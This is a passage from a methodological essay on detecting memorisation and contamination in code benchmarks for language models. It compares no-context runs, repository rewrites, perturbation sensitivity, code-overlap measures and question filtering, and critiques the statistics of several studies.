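| Low without the code, large gain | Understanding; copying or keyword lookup; cued recall | Edit the code so that the correct answer changes |
| Low without the code, small gain | Items too hard; relevant code missing from the prompt or badly placed; faulty reference answers | Supply only the relevant function, and have a person try to answer from it |
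| Low without the code, many refusals | Little memory; a cautious model or prompt | Require an answer, then supply the function's opening lines |
| Lower with the code than without | Chance; distraction; code from a different version | Repeat the runs and read the items that the model keeps losing |
| Two models equal with the code, unequal gains | Equal reading and unequal memory; weaker reading hidden by memory | Test both on unfamiliar code |
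| With the code supplied, high with answer options and low without | Options that are easy to eliminate or match; vague questions; a strict judge | Run both formats without the code, and have people mark a sample of the open answers |

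## Other checks for memorisation and how they compare

A no-context run misses answers that the model recalls only when it sees the code, and its score doesn't separate recall from inference. Most other checks keep the code in the prompt and vary something else, such as the age of the benchmark items or the names in the code.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

An experimenter can score a model on items from before and after its training cutoff, with the code supplied both times. If memory helps, scores should fall after the cutoff. Cued recall contributes to the fall, because the model can see the code. (*Beyond Code Snippets* found such a fall for forum questions, though without supplying the code.)

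Differences in difficulty and the way questions are written can each create or hide a fall in scores after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found no fall for questions that a language model had written from papers, even when those papers were provably in the training data. Language models also write many of the questions about code repositories, including all those in *Code-QA-Bench*, so equal scores before and after the cutoff would not show that a model has no memory of these repositories.

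*InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, uses a sliding version of the test. For each year, it averages a model's scores on all problems from that year onwards, then checks whether the average drops suddenly as the starting year moves forward. The averages for six models changed only gradually.

However, averaging over every later year can make a real drop look gradual. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year between 2020 and 2024 but 40% of those from 2025, with equal numbers of problems per year. Its average is 57% from 2020 onwards, 55% from 2022 and 50% from 2024, so most of the curve falls gently. Scoring each year separately would show the 20-point drop between 2024 and 2025.

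Even with stricter test conditions, benchmarks need items newer than the models they test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) stops agents from looking up solutions during the test, but its repositories and fixes predate the models, which may have memorised them in training.

### A recall probe on SWE-bench Verified

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a form of no-context run with behaviour-preserving rewrites. For the no-context run, human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The model started with the item's identifier and a few of these pieces, without the repository, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that were not in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or asked the model for something more concrete.

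The experts sorted the outcomes into no recall, recall of a file or symbol (such as a function name), recall of the logic of the fix, and recall of the actual patch or tests. For every model, more than 65% of the items showed what the researchers call clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed recall of the patch or tests.

The 65% probably includes a good deal of inference. In one of the Django issues, Django overwrites a programmer's own get_FOO_display() method. Anyone who knows Django well could guess that the fault is in the code for model fields. A competent programmer could also work out the fix, which is to check whether the method already exists before installing it. An LLM could therefore show "recall" of both the file and the logic without having seen the issue.

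The later rounds also gave the model more text and more attempts. The 18% figure is better evidence because exact code is harder to infer, although some fixes are short enough to guess. Running the same probe on issues written after the models' release would show how often experts find apparent recall of issues the models could not have seen.

### Four ways to rewrite a repository

For the second part, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that changes how a repository looks to an agent while leaving its behaviour the same. It works at four levels:

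| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Issue text | A language model rewords the issue; a second model and an engineer check the result |
| 2. Names | Files, modules, classes and functions get new names, so QuerySet might become LedgerSuite |
| 3. Order | Functions, classes and methods change places within a file |
| 4. Implementation | The code around the bug does the same thing in a different way |

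At level 2, the repository stays unchanged. A translator between the agent and the repository converts names in both directions, except those from Python itself or outside libraries. Levels 3 and 4 change the real code, but only in places that the reference fix touches. A rewrite was kept only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

The table gives Pass@1, the share of issues that an agent resolved in a single attempt. The researchers ran Gemini only on the 300 items with the strongest evidence of leakage, and only with all four levels together.

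| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Level 1 | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | |
| Level 2 | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | |
| Level 3 | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | |
| Level 4 | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

The full rewrite lowered Pass@1 by 6.0 to 14.4 points. New names accounted for most of the drop, and rewording the issue had almost no effect. The agents also took many more actions. In the get_FOO_display() example, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the rewritten one to reach the same fix. For the two models whose extra actions the researchers classified, more than 80% of those actions were spent exploring the repository.

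Gemini had the largest fall, but it is unclear whether this was because of the model or because its 300 items were the ones most likely to be memorised. The other models' results could help answer this, because if memory caused the fall, it should be larger on items where the probe found recall of the patch than on items where it found none. The paper does not make this comparison.

### Why the newer issues are the key control

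As with the renamed classes in ClassEval-Obf, the lower score on SWE-bench Verified may not reflect memorisation, because a name like "LedgerSuite" is less informative as well as less familiar. Applying the same rewrite to issues that the model cannot have memorised would control for this, since only the less informative names could lower the score there.

Chen and colleagues ran this control with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after the model's release, taken from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. Pass@1 was 17.27% both with the original repositories and after the full rewrite, and the researchers conclude that the rewrite does not make the tasks inherently harder.

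The control is well designed but small. A score of 17.27% is 19 issues out of 110. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes, which would be four or five issues here. If 10% of the issues had different results in the two settings, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 6 points either way. An interval of that width would rule out a repeat of the 11-point fall, but not the loss of a quarter of the successes.

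The amount of work is more convincing evidence because it does not depend on 19 successes. On SWE-bench Verified, the rewrite raised GPT-5.4-mini's number of actions by 76% and its input tokens by 255%. On the newer issues, the increases were 8% and 22%. If the new names merely made code harder to navigate, the extra work should have been similar in both sets. Familiarity with the older repositories explains the difference better, though that familiarity may be general knowledge of Django rather than recall of particular issues.

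Chen and colleagues also rewrote three of the repositories in *SWE-QA* and asked 144 questions about them. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 4.64 points, from 70.35 to 65.71, and DeepSeek's by only 0.55. They ran no control with newer questions, so GPT-5.4-mini's drop could just as easily have come from less informative names as from the model being less able to rely on memorised code.

Rewriting the code can expose cued recall, which a no-context run misses, because the model is given the code in both the original and rewritten versions. Rewriting does not detect memory that survives the changes, as when a model still recognises a famous program from its structure or the text of its messages.

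### Sudden drops after small changes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use much smaller changes and look at how abruptly a model fails. They assume that a model which has memorised an item depends on its exact form, so its performance collapses after a slight change. A model that has learned the underlying technique should get worse gradually.

They made five increasingly altered versions of each input. For written instructions, a language model produced paraphrases further and further from the original. For code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. If mⱼ is the average score of the model's answers at level j, with level 0 as the original, then:

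sensitivity = the largest value of mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁

(The paper's text defines m as a distance from the reference answer, but its algorithm uses a performance score, which is what the subtraction requires.) Two invented items show what the formula picks out:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Gradual fall | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

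The study covers eight open code models, with between 7 and 33 billion parameters, and 19 datasets:

| Task | Typical sensitivity | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Below 0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Test generation | 0.4 to 0.7 | |
| Program repair | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarisation | Below 0.3 | |

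StarCoder offers a partial check of the method because the paper lists two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, among the model's training data. StarCoder's sensitivity was exceptionally high on APPS, as the theory predicts, but not on CodeContest, so the method flagged only one of the two known cases.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also reflect a gap in knowledge. A model that barely understands a type of problem may solve the usual version but fail a slightly different one, without having memorised either. Chance also raises the score, because the formula takes the largest of five differences. If each level has three answers marked pass or fail, a model that passes half the time whatever the changes will still show a drop of at least a third between some pair of neighbouring levels about 96% of the time.

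Low sensitivity doesn't rule out memorisation either. A model that fails on the original item has no score to lose, so a benchmark that is too hard can look free of memorisation. The low values for summarisation could also arise if the researchers renamed variables but kept the function's name, because the model could still base much of its summary on that name, as in Haldar and Hockenmaier's name-only test.

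### The disagreement over Defects4J

Defects4J is a collection of 854 real bugs from Java projects and their fixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that its low sensitivity reflects generalisation and challenges the common suspicion that models have memorised it. Two years earlier, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues had found Defects4J the most suspect of five bug benchmarks (*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, 2024).

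They looked at how well nine open models could predict the text of the corrected files. One measure was 5-gram accuracy, the share of attempts in which a model, given the preceding code, produced the next five tokens exactly. They compared the benchmarks with repositories from 2024, which the models had probably not seen:

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java (2023) | New Java repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
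| codegen-multi | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 51% | 47% | 47% |

As the last column shows, models can predict about half of the five-token sequences in Java code they have probably never seen, so only accuracy above this baseline suggests memorisation. For codegen-multi, an old model, the excess is 34 points. In one case, the model reproduced part of a Defects4J solution word for word, including the programmer's comments.

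Their other measure, negative log-likelihood, is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For codegen-multi it was 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java code, which correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 86% and 43%. Ramos and colleagues report that Defects4J had the lowest value for every model, but in their full results it did for only five of the nine. Defects4J did have the highest or joint highest 5-gram accuracy for all nine. They also found 80% of the Defects4J source repositories in The Stack, a public collection that many developers use to train code models.

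The two studies can disagree for several reasons:

- They tested different models. Djiré and colleagues did not include codegen-multi, which showed the strongest signs of memory.
- They measured different abilities. A model may be able to continue a file from memory and still fail to use that memory when someone asks it to fix a bug.
- Ramos and colleagues may have detected memory of the faulty files and not of the fixes, as they acknowledge.
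- Familiar code may tolerate small changes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen many copies of the same code could recognise it despite the noise, and that renaming variables may be too weak a change to cause a sudden drop.

The last point undermines their main conclusion about Defects4J, because it means heavy memorisation could produce low sensitivity. The evidence that some models memorised parts of Defects4J is therefore stronger than the evidence that they didn't. How much memorisation raised the models' repair scores is still unknown.

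*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) combines two checks on the same bugs, testing seven models on Defects4J and GitBug-Java. It rewrites the faulty code without changing its behaviour, then compares the drop in repair success with negative log-likelihood, which is lower for code the model predicts better. If repair success drops most on the most predictable bugs, memorisation is the likely reason.

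### Overlap with the reference code

Comparing a model's output with the original code needs no extra runs. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written specification and an empty workspace and asked them to build a whole program. The 186 tasks come from public repositories, but the agents could not see the original code or use the network. The set-up resembles a no-context run, with the specification as the anchor input.

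To look for recall, the researchers cut the generated code and the original into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens. If G is the set of sequences in the generated code and R the set in the original, counting repeats, then:

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

Five of the 13 models copied more than half of their code on at least one task:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
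|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |

The other eight models never exceeded 34% on any of the 186 tasks. Programmers independently implementing the same specification probably wouldn't exceed that by much either, so a value above 75% is strong evidence of verbatim recall. A no-context score alone can't provide such evidence.

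Heavy overlap did not guarantee success. On tasks with more than 50% overlap, Opus 5 solved 9.6 percentage points more than on the rest, Opus 4.8 solved 5.3 more, and Fable 5 solved 0.6 fewer. The high-overlap group has only 25 tasks, so the 95% interval for Opus 5's difference extends about 20 points either way, and a large benefit from memory remains possible.

One reason copied code can fail may be that the program is incomplete. The formula divides by the amount of code the model wrote, so a model that reproduces one remembered file and leaves out the rest of the program can score close to 100%. Success also requires passing every hidden test, and Ding and colleagues had those tests written from scratch.

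The main weakness of comparing a model's code with reference solutions is that it can miss what the model has memorised but expresses in different code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents' work on its test-writing and refactoring tasks and found no clear evidence of leakage, but this can rule out only close copying. A no-context run would be a better check for its 124 questions about codebases, which are answered in ordinary language.

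The opposite error is common on short fixes, because two programmers may write the same line independently. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) compares a model's solutions across separate sessions, on the premise that a memorised solution will come out the same each time. It has a similar weakness, because an obvious solution will also come out the same each time.

### Whether the fix was there to learn

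*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the model trained on the repository and whether the repository contained the fix at that time. It does not judge the model's solutions.

For the first question, they give the model the start of a code fragment and check whether it produces a particular next word. They choose fragments that recur within the repository, and words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. They then test whether the model succeeds more often than it would on unseen code. The best estimates of that baseline rate were about 8% for Python and 20% for Java. Liang and colleagues made no such comparison when they had models continue a fix from the preceding lines.

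The researchers answer the second question without using the model. They look for the fix in the repository as it stood at the model's training cutoff. If the code has changed too much for a clear match, they put the later version into the faulty program and run the benchmark's tests.

On three open models with known training data, the method ranked a contaminated item above a clean one about 90% of the time (an AUC of about 0.9). Four methods based on the models' token probabilities did little better than chance.

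Wu and colleagues then applied it to SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. They concluded that every closed model they analysed had trained on all the repositories in both. The results for one agent using Claude 4 Sonnet are typical of the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified:

| Items | Solved, all items | Solved, "clean" items only |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 384 of 500 (76.8%) | 122 of 174 (70.1%) |
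| Fixes estimated at 1 to 4 hours | 14 of 42 (33.3%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

The paper emphasises the second row, where the success rate fell by 28% in relative terms, and infers that models rely more on memory for harder bugs. The samples are too small to support that inference. The agent solved 8 of the 17 excluded items and 6 of the 25 clean ones, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The other leading entries show similar falls, but their results all come from much the same few items.

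The overall fall of 6.7 points is more reliable, but memorisation may not be the cause. Nearly all the fixes are older than the models' training cutoffs, so most "clean" items are those whose fix someone later rewrote or removed. Code that needs frequent rewriting may also be harder to repair. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could have learned the original fix from an older copy of the repository.

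They also report that the effect of contamination shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5.2% for a Doubao model in 2025. These figures are relative falls in score, so the same drop in percentage points gives a smaller figure when scores are higher. In percentage points, the effect shrank from 9.5 to 4.1.

A "contaminated" verdict means that the model probably had the chance to learn the fix, but many models will not remember it. In 16 of 30 such items that all ten leading entries failed, the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place. A no-context run, by contrast, can show that a model knows something but not where the knowledge came from.

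### What each check needs and detects

| Check | Access to the model | Cost | Kind of memory it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-context run | Text answers | Low: one short prompt per item | Item recall and repository knowledge that the question brings out |
| Staged recall probe | Text answers over several rounds | High: experts judge every item | The same, with more cues and more room for inference |
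| Comparison across the cutoff | Text answers and a reliable cutoff date | Moderate: needs new items of similar difficulty | Mainly item recall, including cued recall |
| Behaviour-preserving rewrite | Text answers or agent runs | High: rewrites need testing, and agents used two to four times as many input tokens | Cued recall and repository knowledge tied to names or layout |
| Small input changes | Text answers | Moderate: dozens of answers per item | Memory that depends on the exact form of the input |
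| Predictability of the text | Token probabilities, so mostly open models | Low | Close memory of whole files, whether or not the model can use it |
| Overlap with reference code | Text output from ordinary runs | Low | Verbatim recall |
| Repository and fix presence | Text answers, a cutoff date and the project's history | High to set up | Memory of the repository, and the opportunity to learn the fix |

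## Removing answerable items and reporting the result

Once a no-context run has identified questions that models can answer without the code, the benchmark's builders can delete those questions, flag them, report scores with and without context for the full set, or switch to different repositories.

Deleting questions that models can answer without the code produces a single score that depends more on the code, which helps because many people only see the headline figure. It also avoids running agents on questions that don't need a repository, but the choice of questions then depends on which models were used to filter them.

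Flagging keeps every question and marks the suspect ones, as Zhang and colleagues do with high closed-book scores. Readers can calculate results with or without the flagged questions, and benchmark builders can revise the flags when new models appear.

Reporting both scores for the full set preserves the most information and keeps the questions representative of what the benchmark's builders set out to ask, but people may still quote only the higher score.

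Choosing obscure or very recent repositories reduces what models can remember, though they can still use general programming knowledge and cues in the questions. Recent code also loses this advantage once developers train models on it. *RepoEviAgent* instead draws only on projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, which makes a no-context run more necessary.

### How SWE-QA-Pro selects its questions

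Lyu and colleagues used new repositories and also deleted answerable questions. Their benchmark, from March 2026, has 260 questions about 26 Python repositories. They sorted about 1.7 million GitHub issues into 48 topics and chose repositories to cover every topic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then explored each repository and wrote questions and reference answers.

They call the repositories "long-tail", meaning little known. The term fits cekit and pybryt better than Pillow, seaborn or yt-dlp, which are widely used. Three of the 26 repositories (Sphinx, SQLFluff and xarray) are also in *SWE-QA*.

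To find questions that didn't need the repository, they had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one directly, in several independent runs. An LLM judge compared the answers with Claude Code's and scored them out of 50. If s̄ₘ(q) is model m's average score on question q, and μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on all the questions, then:

zₘ(q) = (s̄ₘ(q) − μₘ)/σₘ

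difficulty(q) = −(average of zₘ(q) over the three models)

Standardising the scores stops a model with unusually high or widely spread scores from dominating the average. Here are two questions with invented scores:

| Model | Mean (SD) on all questions | Easy question: score | z | Hard question: score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 (4) | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 (5) | 43 | 2.0 | 28 | −1.0 |
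| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 (4) | 37 | 1.5 | 25 | −1.5 |
| Difficulty | | | −1.67 | | +1.17 |

Lyu and colleagues discarded questions with low difficulty, but they don't give the cut-off or the number discarded. Their measure is also relative, with the average difficulty of the candidate questions always set to zero, so many questions would count as hard even if the models could answer nearly all of them. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, avoids this problem with an absolute rule that drops an open-ended question if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both score above 3 out of 5. However, which questions it drops depends on how lenient the judge is.

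### What the models scored

The judge gives 1 to 10 marks each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, so the lowest possible total is 5.

| Model | Used in the filter | Direct, total | With repository, total | Direct, correctness | With repository, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 27.69 | 40.67 | 3.34 | 7.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25.48 | 39.46 | 2.51 | 7.12 |
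| GPT-4o | Yes | 26.58 | 33.08 | 3.08 | 5.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 27.55 | 38.69 | 3.19 | 6.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.74 | 38.47 | 3.42 | 6.86 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | No | 25.44 | 37.30 | 2.65 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 27.91 | 32.08 | 3.04 | 4.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 26.61 | 30.03 | 2.84 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 24.32 | 23.73 | 2.34 | 2.84 |

Claude got little right despite its direct total of 27.69. As in *SWE-QA*, much of the total came from relevance and clarity, here 16.77 marks. On the judge's scale, 2 or 3 for correctness means "many errors". Claude earned half of the marks available above the lowest possible score, but only 26% of those for correctness. With the repository, its correctness more than doubled, while relevance and clarity together rose by only 1.14.

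When Llama-3.3-70B had the repository, its marks for correctness, completeness and reasoning all rose, but its total fell slightly because it lost more on relevance and clarity than it gained on the other three. Its answers became slightly more accurate and harder to read, and the total alone doesn't show the improvement in accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues see the gap between the two conditions as evidence that the filter worked. Access to the repository clearly helped, even for models not used in the filter, such as Devstral, which gained 11.9 points. But without scores for the unfiltered questions, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the filter.

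### Low scores that are partly luck

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions without seeing the code and guesses on the other 60. It will get about 15 of those right by luck. If the benchmark's builders delete the roughly 55 questions it answered correctly, its score from that run on the remaining 45 is necessarily zero. If it guesses again on those 45, it will get about 11 right, or 25%. The no-context score therefore has to come from a new run after the filtering.

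Averaging several runs, as Lyu and colleagues did, reduces this effect but does not eliminate it, because some questions will still have had an unlucky set of answers or a harsh judge.

Filtering also removes good questions that models guess correctly by luck. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) deleted reading questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. If the models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, this rule would still delete 15.6% of the questions.

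### Which models the filter handicaps

Filtering removes the questions that the filter models could answer without context, but other models can still answer some of the rest. Eltahir and colleagues therefore excluded their three filter models when they measured how much accuracy models lost without the passage.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured the effect on 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed each question that it got right at least five times. These are the results on the 8,128 questions that remained, again with only the options shown:

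| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter model) | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

Haiku scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the filter had kept questions on which it tended to choose a wrong option. The stronger models could still pick the right option on many of them. Ovcharov found no sign that they were recalling the published exam, so they were probably inferring the answers from their knowledge of law. On a sample of the rejected questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79%, so the filter had found real weaknesses, but it had missed some that a better model could exploit.

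This result comes from one law exam and one filter model, but filtering is no safer for code. Newer models may also have trained on later copies of the repositories, or on the questions themselves, because Lyu and colleagues have posted all 260 publicly. Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

The results for *SWE-QA-Pro* show some signs of the same handicap. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which were not used in the filter, have higher direct scores (without the repository) than all three filter models. The filter models average 4.4 points more than the other six with the repository, but 0.2 points less without it. Gemini drops from second place with the repository to seventh without it, behind the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On *SWE-QA*, which did not use such a filter, Gemini's direct score was 54.71 out of 100, level with a Qwen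 coding model of 480 billion parameters.

Another explanation is that smaller models may be worse at searching a repository, which would widen the gap only when the repository is available. Claude was a filter model but still came third without the repository, perhaps because Claude Code wrote the first version of the reference answers. Direct scores on the discarded questions would help test these explanations. Without those scores, it would be unwise to conclude from gains of 13.0 points for Claude and 9.7 for GPT-4.1 that Claude gets more from code.

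*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, filters out answerable questions using five open-weight models instead of the commercial models it ranks. This avoids handicapping the commercial models and makes the comparison between them fairer, but a stronger model may still know the answers to many of the remaining questions.

### Faulty and obscure questions survive

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets a low score and the question looks hard. One question in *SWE-QA-Pro* asks why Hy, a programming language that runs on Python, creates redundant variables for nested conditions. Claude Code's answer attributed them to Hy's general design, but human annotators later found that the real cause was a built-in command that bypasses an optimisation already in the compiler. A model that gave the correct explanation could have lost marks during the filtering.

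Lyu and colleagues describe the human corrections as coming after the filter. Rescoring the direct answers against the corrected references would catch questions that only looked hard because the original reference was wrong.

The proportion of faulty questions grows as the filter gets stricter. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, kept only the 3,466 of 68,214 questions that four models had all failed. Those models could see the images, so the filter selected for difficulty rather than testing without context, but the same arithmetic applies. If 1% of the original answers had been wrong and all the questions with wrong answers had survived the filter, they would make up about 20% of the final set. *KMMMU* guards against this by checking the answers separately, using official keys and human reviewers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes selecting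 questions for a model with search tools, notes that the reference answer is often wrong when a weak model beats a strong one on a question.

Filtering also tends to remove questions about a project's main ideas and keep those about obscure details, because tutorials and documentation explain the main ideas and a model may have memorised them. One surviving question is about how test-coverage data gets from a project's test run to an outside reporting service. The answer is mostly a few lines in a configuration file. Those lines matter to the project's maintainers, but a correct answer is weak evidence that a model understands what the library does.

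The mix of questions may also have shifted. Lyu and colleagues aimed for a rough balance, but the final set has 77 "where" questions and 51 "what" questions. "Where" questions are hard to answer from memory, as the closed-book scores in *Code-QA-Bench* showed, but a keyword search often finds the answer. With access to the repository, the five commercial models scored highest on "where" questions, averaging 39.97 out of 50, compared with 36.78 on "why" questions. A filter that keeps more "where" questions will increase the context gain without making the benchmark a better test of understanding.

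For most benchmarks, the best choice is to keep all the valid questions, flag those that models can answer without the context, and report scores with and without them. If the builders do delete questions, they should publish the deleted set, the rule for deletion and the names of the filter models, so that others can repeat the test with newer models.

### A model report

The following results are for one model on an invented benchmark with two tasks, each with 400 items from 20 repositories. The builders deleted no items. Brackets give 95% intervals, widened using the earlier adjustment for items from the same repository, assuming a correlation of 0.037.

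| | Four-option questions | Finding the faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| With code | 78% (73 to 83) | 70% (64 to 76) |
| Without code | 46% (40 to 52) | 44% (38 to 50) |
| Context gain | 32 points (25 to 39) | 26 points (19 to 33) |
| Floor from guessing | 25% | 6%, by naming each project's most often changed file |
| Without code, on items newer than the training cutoff | 31% | 33% |
| Right in both conditions | 164 items | 160 items |
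| Right only with code | 148 items | 120 items |
| Right only without code | 20 items | 16 items |
| Wrong in both | 68 items | 104 items |

The counts let readers run the paired tests described earlier. The rest of the report should contain:

| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Both prompts in full, the tools and turns allowed, and the judge's instructions |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings, training cutoff and dates of the runs |
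| Item-level table | One row per item, with its repository, its score in every run of each condition, and whether it has a flag |
| Replies | The full text of every answer, with refusals and technical errors marked separately |

Ovcharov's experience shows why these records matter. When Ovcharov reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a different provider, the model chose a different option on 6.7% of the questions, although its overall score barely changed. For another model, the software had recorded 67 technical errors as empty replies. Without full replies from the main runs, Ovcharov could not count the answers that the software had misread.

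For multiple-choice questions, the floor should also account for a model's preference for certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of Ovcharov's filtered questions, and A was correct on 29% of all the filtered questions. The estimated score from position preference alone is how often the model chooses each position times how often that position is correct, summed over all positions. For Llama this gives 28.7%, close to its actual 29.2%, so the content of the options contributed almost nothing to its score.

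The report should end by stating what the gap allows readers to conclude. For the invented benchmark, that could be:

> Access to the code raised this model's score by 32 points on questions and 26 points on finding faulty files, so the model used the code. These gains do not show whether it followed the program's logic or looked up the answers, or how well it would do on unfamiliar repositories.
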